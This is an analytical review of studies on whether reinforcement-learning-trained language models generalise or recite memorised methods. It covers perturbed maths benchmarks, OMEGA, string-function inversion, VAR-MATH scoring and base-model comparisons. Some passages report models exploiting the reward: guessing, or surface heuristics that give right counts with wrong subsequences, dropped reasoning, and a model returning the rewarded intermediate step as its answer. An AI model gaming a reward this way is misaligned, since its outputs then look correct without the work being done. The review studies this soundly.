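Most of the changed classic puzzles were easier than their originals, so a model that recited the old solution did more work than it needed to. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead edited difficult mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer gives the answer, and all 18 models tested did worse. It's hard to know how much of the drop came from recitation, because the edits also made the problems harder. Later experiments address this more directly by training a model on one kind of problem and then testing it where the method it practised fails or isn't enough.

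### Simple edits and hard edits

In one of the original problems, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, and 10 blocks of three consecutive seats, one for each choice of the person in the middle. The probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

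A simple edit, such as seating twelve people instead of ten, would leave this method valid, and the same count would give 12/220, or 3/55. In the paper's example of a hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the solver must find the probability that the first and second presenters sit next to each other and the second and third do too. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second, which happens one time in three. The answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

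Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this variant in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it correctly wrote that all three people must sit together, but then followed the original solution and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues define a hard edit as a change to a problem that stops the original method from solving it. The round-table variant fits this definition loosely, because the old count is still the first half of the solution. Other hard edits raise the degree of a polynomial so that it no longer factors easily, or make a number so large that nobody could check every case by hand.

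The set has 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, each with one simple and one hard variant. Twelve PhD students wrote the variants, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible while making sure the answer changed. An independent annotator checked each answer, and the team rechecked every problem where OpenAI's o1-mini gave a different answer from the key. The machine-written variants of MATH and AIME problems were checked much less thoroughly.

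These are the scores of seven of the models, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| o1-preview | 87.81 | 87.81 | 72.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.17 | 82.80 | 67.03 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.78 | 51.61 | 27.24 |

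In the paper's headline comparison, o1-mini scores 16.49 points lower on problems with hard edits than on those with simple edits, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores 12.9 points lower. Measured from the original problems, the drops are 15.78 and 14.33 points. All the models predate 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The three models built for long reasoning scored 14 to 16 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, while the other four in the table scored 21 to 32 points lower. There is no evidence here that the reasoning models relied more on the old method than the others did. But they were also stronger to begin with, and without results for their starting models, we can't tell what reinforcement learning contributed.

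### Recitation or a harder problem

Hard edits are designed to require more advanced mathematics, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that they also make the problems more complex to solve. The simple edits control for new wording and new numbers, but not for difficulty.

To distinguish errors caused by recitation from those caused by greater difficulty, Huang and colleagues examined hard variants that a model failed even though it had solved the original problem or the simple variant. They compared the wrong solution with the correct ones, looking for signs that the model had kept the original problem's conditions, used its technique without checking that it still applied, or answered its question instead of the new one. In samples of 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to this kind of memorization.

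There were 56 such problems for o1-mini. If the 40% is right, memorization made it fail about 22 of the 279 problems, which is 8 points, or half of its drop. But the 40% is only eight errors out of 20, and with a sample that small the true share could easily be 20% or 60%.

The category also covers quite different mistakes. Another original problem asks for all integers *n* that satisfy

⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2

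where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The hard variant replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly, found 10 and 13, and gave both numbers instead of just 10. It had adapted the method without trouble and missed only the changed request at the end.

Counting only the wrong answers that match the original problem's answer is a stricter measure. On the hard variants, these made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and 13 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 171. Huang and colleagues expect memorization to become the next bottleneck as models improve, and matching answers do make up a larger share of errors for o1-mini, the stronger model. That share is larger because o1-mini made far fewer errors of other kinds. It gave matching answers on 3.2% of all problems, compared with 4.7% for Claude.

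### Showing the model the original

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example. With simple edits, this helped nearly every model, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58.42% to 83.15%. With hard edits, o1-mini scored 78.49% with or without the example, because it solved 24 more problems with the example but failed 24 others that it had solved without it.

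The researchers interpret the newly wrong answers as cases where the example misled the model, but some of them must be chance. On the rounding problem, o1-mini succeeded in only 15 of 20 attempts with nothing changed, so one attempt with the example and one without it would often differ even if the example had no effect. On balance, seeing the old method did not harm o1-mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the example, Claude got 57 problems newly right and 27 newly wrong. Both models also scored higher when the example was the original problem than when it was a random one from the same branch of mathematics, by 2.5 points for o1-mini and 8.6 for Claude.

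Huang and colleagues suspect that training on a narrow range of problems hurts a model's performance on hard edits. Testing this requires training a model on a controlled set of problems.

### Larger, combined and unfamiliar problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMEGA* with problems that a program generates from 40 templates. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, usually on 1,000 easy problems from one or two templates, and then tested it on problems with three degrees of difference from the training problems.

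Explorative tests use larger problems of the same type, such as a logic puzzle with more people in it. Compositional tests combine two skills that the model practised separately. After practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, for instance, the model has to find the greatest common divisor of

*x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4

These factor as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

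Transformative tests stay on the same topic, but the practised method fails or becomes far too long. A practice problem asks how many different five-letter words can be formed from three *c*'s, two *a*'s and two *t*'s. The natural method is to split the words by their number of *c*'s. There are 40 words with three *c*'s, 60 with two and 30 with one, which makes 130. In the test problem, the words have *n* letters and there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases no longer works well, because their number grows with *n*. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout, since each of those would need *n* copies of its letter. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

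Training almost always helped with the practised kind of problem. How much of the gain carried over depended on the test. These are three of the results, as changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Practice | Test | Change on practised problems | Change on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Larger logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Geometry | More complex geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Ranks of matrices | Matrices with a special pattern | +56 | −30 |

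Training on easier problems did not always help with harder ones, even of the same type. Training on easy greatest common divisor problems raised accuracy at the next level of difficulty from 6% to 10%. At the hardest level, accuracy stayed at 3% even after the model had trained on every level below.

In the compositional tests, the model often became good at both skills without becoming much better at combining them. Practice raised its accuracy on one kind of polygon problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but its accuracy on most combined problems rose by only a few points, and on the polynomial divisor problems it didn't rise at all. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. Those gains shrank when the team replaced either skill with a related one, so the model can combine skills when they closely fit the new problem.

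In most of the seven transformative settings, the starting model scored below 20%, and after training it often scored 0%. Its score rose by 10 points in one setting, about circles. When Sun and colleagues read the solutions, they found that the model was still using the old method and succeeding only on variants simple enough for that method to work.

Matrix rank is the only setting where the model's accuracy before training was high enough to fall much. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, those that can be built from the rest. The practised method, Gaussian elimination, finds it by subtracting multiples of rows from one another. The test matrix has a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a 0 everywhere else. Its rows alternate between two patterns, so the rank is 2 whenever the matrix has at least two rows. Accuracy on such problems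 fell from 70% before training to 40% after.

This is a full four-way comparison, but each transformative setting had only 20 to 50 test problems. If the two scores are independent, the drop is therefore only two to three standard errors, and it is the worst of seven results. The practised method, Gaussian elimination, also still works on this matrix, because subtracting the first two rows from the others leaves exactly two nonzero rows.

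It really does stop working in one of the polynomial problems:

*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0

The practised method is to list all the fractions that could be roots and try them, but none of them is a root. Substituting *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns the equation into a quadratic in *t*⁵, but few people would find that substitution unaided. A model that abandoned the old method at once would probably still fail, so a score near zero on such problems is weak evidence of recitation. It does show that reinforcement learning on the easier problems didn't teach the substitution, but that training could not have rewarded it.

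### A method the model learned and then dropped

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, found a stranger failure, in which the model stopped using the practised method even though it would still have worked. Each of their problems gives the Python code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and asks for several different inputs that produce that output.

In one problem, the function adds the last digit to the first, drops the last digit, and replaces each remaining number with its remainder on division by 5. The model has to find three inputs that give the output 424331344, which it can do by working backwards. The input must have ten digits, and the middle eight can be 2, 4, 3, 3, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The first and last digits must add up to 4, 9 or 14, which all leave a remainder of 4. Using 4 and 0, 3 and 1, and 2 and 2 gives 4243313440, 3243313441 and 2243313442.

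The alternative is enumeration, which means guessing whole strings and checking them. Of the ten billion ten-digit strings, 5,120 give the right output, or about one in two million.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version of GRPO on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find. Afterwards, it scored about 91% on six new functions under the same conditions. Gemini 3.0 Flash, which classified the written solutions, counted 85% of them as derivations. (It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 96 of 100 solutions.)

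The researchers then made the problems harder in four ways. Asking for more inputs did little harm, and accuracy stayed above 80%. The share of derivations fell below half with longer outputs, with longer outputs and more inputs together, and with functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was just 6.0%. Most failures were long runs of guesses that continued until the model reached its token limit.

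The remedy was to mix in an equal number of problems with one-to-one functions, where each output comes from exactly one input. An example is reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. These problems are less like the tests, because they ask for a single input, and by the researchers' measures they aren't harder than the others. These are the results on the length-changing functions, in percent:

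| Practice problems | Accuracy | Share of derivations |
|---|---|---|
| Several inputs per output | 6.0 | 48.0 |
| Equal mix with one-to-one functions | 25.2 | 91.6 |

The two models did equally well under the conditions they had practised. Over three training runs, accuracy on the length-changing functions averaged 5.3% without the one-to-one functions and 21.7% with them, so the difference is not due to chance in a single run. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't help, so greater variety is an unlikely explanation.

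### Why the second kind of practice helped

Pang and Wang's explanation starts with how often a guess earns a reward. For example, a function might replace each digit with the difference between it and the next one, comparing the last digit with the first. The output is 22 whenever the two input digits differ by 2, which is true of 16 of the 100 two-digit strings, so a blind guess at the input is right 16% of the time. With a one-to-one function it would be right 1% of the time, so training would reinforce guessing far less.

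They also show how a reward for the final answer can favour good intermediate steps. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the model will end up with a correct answer, given the *t* tokens it has written so far. At the end this probability is 1 or 0, the same as the reward *R*, so the changes along the way add up to the reward minus the initial probability:

*R* − *p*₀ = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*R* − *p*ₜ₋₁)

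In the last bracket, *t* is the full length of the attempt. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, but averaged over many attempts in large groups, its update credits each token in proportion to how much that token changes *p*. A step that rules out thousands of wrong inputs therefore gets more credit than one more guess, and the credit for useless lines in successful attempts cancels out on average.

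This argument holds for reinforcement learning on any task with a right-or-wrong reward. It explains why training favours derivation, and why it does so more strongly when the functions are one-to-one, but not why a model that derives its answers 85% of the time goes back to guessing when the strings get longer.

Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its solution would be a derivation or an enumeration. For the model without one-to-one practice, the classifier beat the baseline even before the model had written any reasoning. For the other model, it did so only after the written reasoning had gone through the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may choose its strategy in advance, whatever the function is. That is possible, but the model has already processed the whole prompt, including the code, before it starts reasoning,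 so an early choice could still depend on the function.

The model can also choose the right strategy and still fail. With three one-to-one problems for every ordinary one, it used derivation even more often than with the equal mix but was less accurate. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer inputs than the problem required. Even with the equal mix, it failed to solve three quarters of the length-changing problems, although nearly all its solutions were derivations.

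The benefit may extend to ordinary mathematics, but the evidence is weak. The model with mixed practice averaged 39.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for the model without it and 35.1% for the starting model. Seven problems from three small contests account for most of the difference between the two trained models.

The finding comes from one starting model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. They set aside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 27.1% on the practised kind of problem, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after 20 updates. It therefore remains unclear whether a stronger model would also stop using derivation.

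### Right counts without right solutions

A model may not learn the intended method if a guess can earn the reward. Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* with two tasks whose final answer is a count, so they could check whether a correct count came with a correct solution.

In the scheduling task, the model picks as many activities as possible from a timetable without overlap. A reliable method is to sort the activities by finishing time and take each one that doesn't clash with the last one taken. In the subsequence task, the model looks for the longest rising series in a list of numbers, keeping their order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the series is 335, 452, 606, and the count is 3. Every problem has exactly one best solution.

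The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding only the count. They then tested it on lists of lengths it had not practised on, taking its most common answer over 256 attempts. The model had learned something about scheduling, since its share of correct counts rose from about 24% to 68% and its share of exactly correct schedules from 0.4% to 34%.

On the subsequence problems, training improved the model's counts, but the subsequences it gave were still mostly wrong. The model also stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates. Because the count is a small whole number, a decent estimate based on how the list looks will often be right. Alam and Rastogi conclude that training had reinforced superficial heuristics like this.

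The researchers also looked for evidence of a shortcut by trying to predict the model's counts from simple features of each list, such as its range and its longest unbroken rise. *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, rose from −0.002 before training to 0.741 after. But the features include the results of short searches for the longest series, which are close to the true answer, so they would also predict the counts of a model that solved every problem properly. A model that the researchers rewarded for finding the exact series was slightly more predictable, at 0.781. The first model's wrong series and the disappearance of its reasoning are better evidence of a shortcut.

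That change of reward also greatly improved the solutions. Rewarding only the exact series raised the share of correct series from about 8% to 42%, and rewarding the exact schedule raised the share of correct schedules from 34% to 72%.

Even the better schedulers didn't clearly use the textbook method. They often began by writing out a "sorted" list of activities, but the order was fully correct in only about 2% of cases. The list may still have helped, since one misplaced activity makes the order count as wrong, while a schedule can still be correct despite a few sorting mistakes. Rewarding the sorting step by itself led the model to give the sorted list as its final answer, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

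### How good the starting model has to be

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a method that never succeeds. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, using Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, specifies which influence which and with what probabilities, and asks how likely one of them is to have each value.

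The researchers trained each model on one of three types of question, with either GRPO or SFT, and tested it on all three. Association questions ask what follows from observing a variable, and intervention questions ask what happens if someone sets it. For example, seeing wet grass is evidence that it rained, but hosing the lawn doesn't make rain more likely. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if a variable had been different, given what did happen.

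At 7 and 32 billion parameters, GRPO did better than SFT on association and intervention questions, and whenever the test used a different type of question from the practice. At 3 billion parameters, it did worse than SFT on the practised type. When models both practised and were tested on counterfactual questions, GRPO did worse than SFT at every size.

The comparison with SFT has the same weakness as the original experiment with changed card values, because the SFT examples contained only answers. Reasoning alone made a large difference. When Lu and colleagues told the 32B model to reason, with no further training, it beat the 32B model trained with SFT on association and intervention questions. Part of GRPO's advantage therefore comes from letting the model reason at all.

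The changes in strategy after GRPO are more informative. The 7B and 32B models more often worked step by step, computing one variable's probability at a time, especially on the more complex questions. This is far easier than adding up every combination of the other variables. If the ten variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, finding the last variable's probability by adding up every combination takes 2⁹ = 512 terms, each a product of ten numbers. Working along the chain takes nine steps with two products each. The models also made fewer mistakes in the probability formulas, such as treating an intervention as an observation.

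Unlike the larger models, the 3B model did less calculation after training. Before training, it tried to do the sums but rarely got them right. Afterwards, it mostly gave an answer with no calculation. The reward was the same as for the larger models, but the 3B model's attempts at careful work had so rarely been rewarded that GRPO had little to reinforce.

Counterfactual questions seem to have been too hard for models of all three sizes. The standard approach is to draw the graph twice, once for what happened and once for the imagined case. In the solutions the researchers read, no model tried this before or after training. Explaining the approach in the prompt hardly changed accuracy.

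### When a learned strategy carried over

The starting model has to be able to carry out the strategy some of the time. With the probability sums, the larger models could do this but the 3B model could not. This ability isn't enough by itself, since the string model had become very good at derivation when it went back to guessing. Practice in which guesses were seldom rewarded helped there, and asking for the exact subsequence had a similar effect. In both cases the researchers changed the practice problems or the reward, not the learning algorithm. Developers can check for this problem before training by measuring how often a guess would earn the reward.

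The old strategy also has to work on the new problem, perhaps with more steps. It did for larger logic puzzles and for probability questions of a different type. None of these experiments shows a model inventing a method that was never rewarded in training. However, all four training studies relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models, and three used the 7B model for their main results, so stronger models might need less help.

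## Contest problems with only the numbers changed

When a tester changes only the numbers in a problem, the old method still works, so a model that knows the method should do about as well as before. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) ran this test on three sets of contest problems, partly in response to reports that even random rewards can raise benchmark scores. They report that small models trained by reinforcement learning (RL) lost an average of 48%, 59% and 73% of their scores on the three sets, and conclude that some RL methods rely on superficial heuristics. But most of the loss comes from a scoring rule that requires five correct answers in a row. The two trained models that can be compared with their starting models both did far better on the changed problems after RL than before.

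### From a fixed problem to a template

Two of the sets are AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each. The third, AMC23, has 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the easier contests that students take to qualify for AIME. One of the original problems asks for the area of the region where

||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1

To make a template, Yao and colleagues replace the constant with a letter:

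||*x*| − *a*| + ||*y*| − *a*| ≤ *a*

The signs of *x* and *y* make no difference, so the region has four mirror-image pieces, one in each quadrant. Where *x* and *y* are both positive, the condition becomes |*x* − *a*| + |*y* − *a*| ≤ *a*. This is a square standing on one corner, centred at (*a*, *a*), with diagonals of length 2*a* and therefore an area of 2*a*². The square touches the axes without crossing them, so the four pieces don't overlap and the total area is 8*a*². The original answer is therefore 8, and with *a* = 3 the answer is 72.

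In some problems, several numbers must change together. An AIME 2025 problem places six points *A* to *F* in order on a line and a seventh point, *G*, off the line. The solver gets seven lengths, including *AC* = 26, *BD* = 22 and *AF* = 73, and must find the area of triangle *BGE*. The template varies the distance *x* from *B* to *C*, so *AC* = *x* + 18, *BD* = *x* + 14 and *AF* = *x* + 65, and the area is 12(*x* + 31). The original has *x* = 8 and an area of 468.

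The researchers derived such formulas by hand for 37 of the AMC23 problems, 24 from AIME 2024 and 25 from AIME 2025.

### Loose and strict scores

Each template gives up to five variants, and the small and medium-sized models answered each variant 16 times. To score a problem, Yao and colleagues draw one of the 16 answers at random for each variant. Let *c*₁ be 1 if the answer to the first variant is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for the others. With five variants, the two scores are

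loose = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄ + *c*₅) / 5

strict = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅

Yao and colleagues repeat the draw many times and average the results over all draws and problems. The loose score is ordinary accuracy on the variants. The strict score, which they recommend as the main measure, gives credit for a problem only if the model answers all its variants correctly.

A strict score can be very low without any recitation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, it solves all five with probability

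0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Its loose score is 80% and its strict score is 33%. The same thing would happen with five copies of a single unchanged problem.

Real strict scores are usually higher than this calculation suggests, because a model tends to fail on several variants of the same problem. If it solves every variant of eight problems in ten and no variant of the other two, its loose and strict scores are both 80%. Most models always solve some problems, never solve others, and sometimes solve the rest, so their strict scores fall between these two cases. (A strict score can fall below 33% if one variant of each problem is much harder than the rest, but it can never exceed the loose score.) For example, one of the trained models has a loose score of 54.4% on AMC23. Its strict score would be 5% if it had an equal chance on every variant, but it is 36.8%.

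The reported drops compare the strict score on the variants with ordinary accuracy on the originals, where one correct answer is enough. A fair comparison would also require five correct answers in a row to each original problem. The researchers sampled enough answers to calculate that score but don't report it. Without it, the loose score is the better measure of the effect of changing the numbers.

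### The scores and the headline average

These are the AMC23 results in percent. The last column gives the drop from the original score to the strict score as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Original | Variants, loose | Variants, strict | Strict drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 94.5 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 22.9 |
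| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 | 52.2 | 33.6 | 45.3 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 30.2 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 | 90.6 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 24.4 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
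| o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 6.6 |

The abstract gives an average drop of 47.9% on AMC23 for models trained by reinforcement learning. That figure is the average of the first six rows of the table. The first row is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Yao and colleagues included as the untrained base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has the largest drop in the table, and the average without it is 38.5%.

Light-R1-7B-DS doesn't belong in the average either. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Light-R1*) made it by SFT on about 3,000 difficult examples and used reinforcement learning only on a 14-billion-parameter model. Yet Yao and colleagues give Light-R1-7B-DS as their first example of fragile generalisation in RL-tuned models.

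The four remaining 7B models have average strict drops of 41% on AMC23, 60% on AIME 2024 and 72% on AIME 2025. Removing the two misplaced models therefore hardly changes the AIME averages. Changing the measure has a far larger effect, as the same models' loose drops average only 12%, 17% and 11%. The rest of the strict drop comes from requiring models to get every variant right.

The AIME scores, also in percent, follow the same pattern:

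| Model | AIME 2024 | Loose | Strict | AIME 2025 | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 15.8 | 13.4 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 41.5 | 39.0 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 15.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 23.8 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
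| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.8 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.1 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 58.8 |
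| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

### Matching each model with its starting model

The tables contain two untrained models, so they allow the four-way comparison for any trained model that started from one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that they trained Oat-Zero-7B directly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a modified GRPO on MATH problems from the three hardest levels. *DAPO* (2025) likewise describes reinforcement learning applied directly to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. These are the two clean pairs. The scores are in percent, with the loose score for the variants:

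| Trained model and contest | Original, before → after | Variants, before → after | Relative drop, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B, AMC23 | 36.9 → 65.6 | 22.7 → 54.4 | 38.5 → 17.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, AIME 2024 | 10.8 → 34.0 | 7.9 → 22.3 | 27.1 → 34.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B, AIME 2025 | 4.8 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 8.4 | 34.2 → 7.9 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AMC23 | 33.4 → 92.3 | 27.4 → 85.7 | 18.2 → 7.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.8 → 51.7 | 7.9 → 50.9 | 9.6 → 1.5 |
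| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 3.5 → 37.3 | 2.8 → 32.2 | 21.2 → 13.5 |

On AMC23, Oat-Zero-7B gained 28.7 points on the original problems and 31.7 on the variants with only the numbers changed. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 58.9 points on the originals and 58.3 on the variants. Under the strict scoring that Yao and colleagues prefer, Oat-Zero-7B gained 34.8 points and DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 66.7. The relative drop shrank in five of the six rows.

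These results contradict the claim that RL methods "fail to generalize beyond specific numerical forms", because nearly all of the improvement carried over to new numbers. The trained models did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals, but so did their starting models, and the relative drop was usually larger for the starting models. Yao and colleagues also note that contamination seems to affect the base models most, which makes it hard to blame reinforcement learning for the drop.

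The exception is Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024, where it gained 23.2 points on the originals and only 14.4 on the variants. DAPO-Qwen-32B and Light-R1-7B-DS did almost as well on the variants as on the originals, so the variants aren't much harder in general. Some of Oat-Zero-7B's gain may therefore depend on the particular problems in AIME 2024. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with unaltered problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. In their runs, Oat-Zero-7B beat its starting model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and by 0.1 on AIME 2025. Its reinforcement learning used problems from MATH, not AIME 2024, but could have made it better at recalling problems it had met earlier. The developers could also have chosen the settings that happened to do best on AIME 2024. The sample is also very small, with only 30 problems, and the gap between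 the model's original and variant scores amounts to three and a half of them.

The size of the gains depends heavily on how the tester prompts the starting model. When Liu and colleagues varied the fixed wording around the problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AMC accuracy ranged from 0% to 45.8%. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who tuned the settings for each model and averaged ten runs, measured 56.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AMC23 and 66.2% for Oat-Zero-7B. That is a gain of 10 points, compared with 28.7 in the table, so much of the table's gain probably reflects a badly prompted starting model. If better prompting also added 19 points to the starting model's score on the variants, the gain there would be about 12 points. Both gains would then be modest but still about equal.

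The base models of the other 7B models are harder to identify. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, SimpleRL-Zoo-7B has two versions, one trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the other from the general Qwen2.5-7B. Its scores here are closer to those of the first version. If that version was tested, it gained 24.5 points on the AMC23 originals and 29.5 on the variants. Sources disagree about the base of Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. *AgentMath* (2025) lists it as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues place the model among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

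The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) states that Skywork-OR1-Math-7B was trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from R1's worked solutions, so comparing it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be misleading. Light-R1-7B-DS was trained from the same distilled model by SFT, which allows a rough comparison of training methods. Skywork's strict drops on the three contests were 23%, 42% and 37%, and Light-R1's were 30%, 42% and 48%. The model trained by reinforcement learning was no more fragile than the one trained by SFT, though their training data also differed.

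Both of these scores are probably too low. Yao and colleagues cut off the 7B models' answers at 8,192 tokens, which is short for models that reason at length. Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6% on AMC23 under this limit, and 90.0% when Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. A cut-off answer usually counts as wrong, and strict scoring lowers the score further when a model exceeds the limit on only some attempts.

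### What a reciting model would still get right

A model can pass some of the templates by reciting the original answer. Yao and colleagues print eleven AMC23 templates in full, and in three of them the answer never changes. In one, a frog on the number line starts at 0 and jumps forward *m* places with probability 1/2ᵐ, and the task is to find the probability that it lands on 10. The template changes 10 to other numbers, but the probability is 1/2 for all of them. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, so it is always 3.

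In four of the other templates, the letter has five possible values, one of which is the original number. If the test uses all five, one of the variants is the original problem. The AIME sets also seem to include some unchanged problems that have no template. Five variants from each of the 24 AIME 2024 templates make 120 problems, but the published total is 126, and the difference equals the number of problems without a template. The AIME 2025 total fits the same pattern.

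For these reasons the loose drop understates how much a model depends on familiar numbers. If the eleven printed templates are typical, a model that only repeated its answers to the originals could keep about 30% of its AMC23 score under strict scoring. Oat-Zero-7B kept 56% and DAPO-Qwen-32B kept 76%, so both must have solved many variants in some other way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept only 5%. A model that reliably recited those answers would have kept more, so the 94.5% drop mostly shows that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

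The answer keys are better than the machine-written keys for the MATH and AIME problems with changed rules and conditions. The formulas for all eleven printed AMC23 templates are correct, but one AIME 2024 template has a serious flaw. In the original problem, a lottery player picks four numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the answer is 116. The template replaces only the 10, so a variant might have the set {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 12}. Taken literally, that set still has ten numbers and the answer is still 116, but the key gives 202, the answer for the numbers 1 to 12. If the models were given the problem as printed, a model that took the set literally and answered 116 would be marked wrong, and one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024.

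New numbers can also change the difficulty. One AMC23 problem defines a function that depends on the prime factors of its input, and asks for its value at 2023, which is 7 × 17 × 17 and easy to factor by hand. A variant uses 2021, which is 43 × 47 and takes longer. Score differences of a few points between originals and variants could easily come from such changes in difficulty.

### Larger models and newer tests

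The four largest models in the tables lost very little when only the numbers changed. On AMC23, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on the original problems, and its loose score on the variants was 0.8 points lower. The drop was 4.5 points on AIME 2024 and 6.3 on AIME 2025, though some of the AIME 2024 drop could come from the lottery problem alone. Under strict scoring, its AIME 2025 score fell by 20 points, from 81.5% to 61.3%. Yao and colleagues take such drops as evidence that changed numbers remain a fundamental challenge even for frontier models. But 14 of those 20 points come from having to solve all the variants, and there is no measurement of how often R1 would solve an unchanged problem five times in a row.

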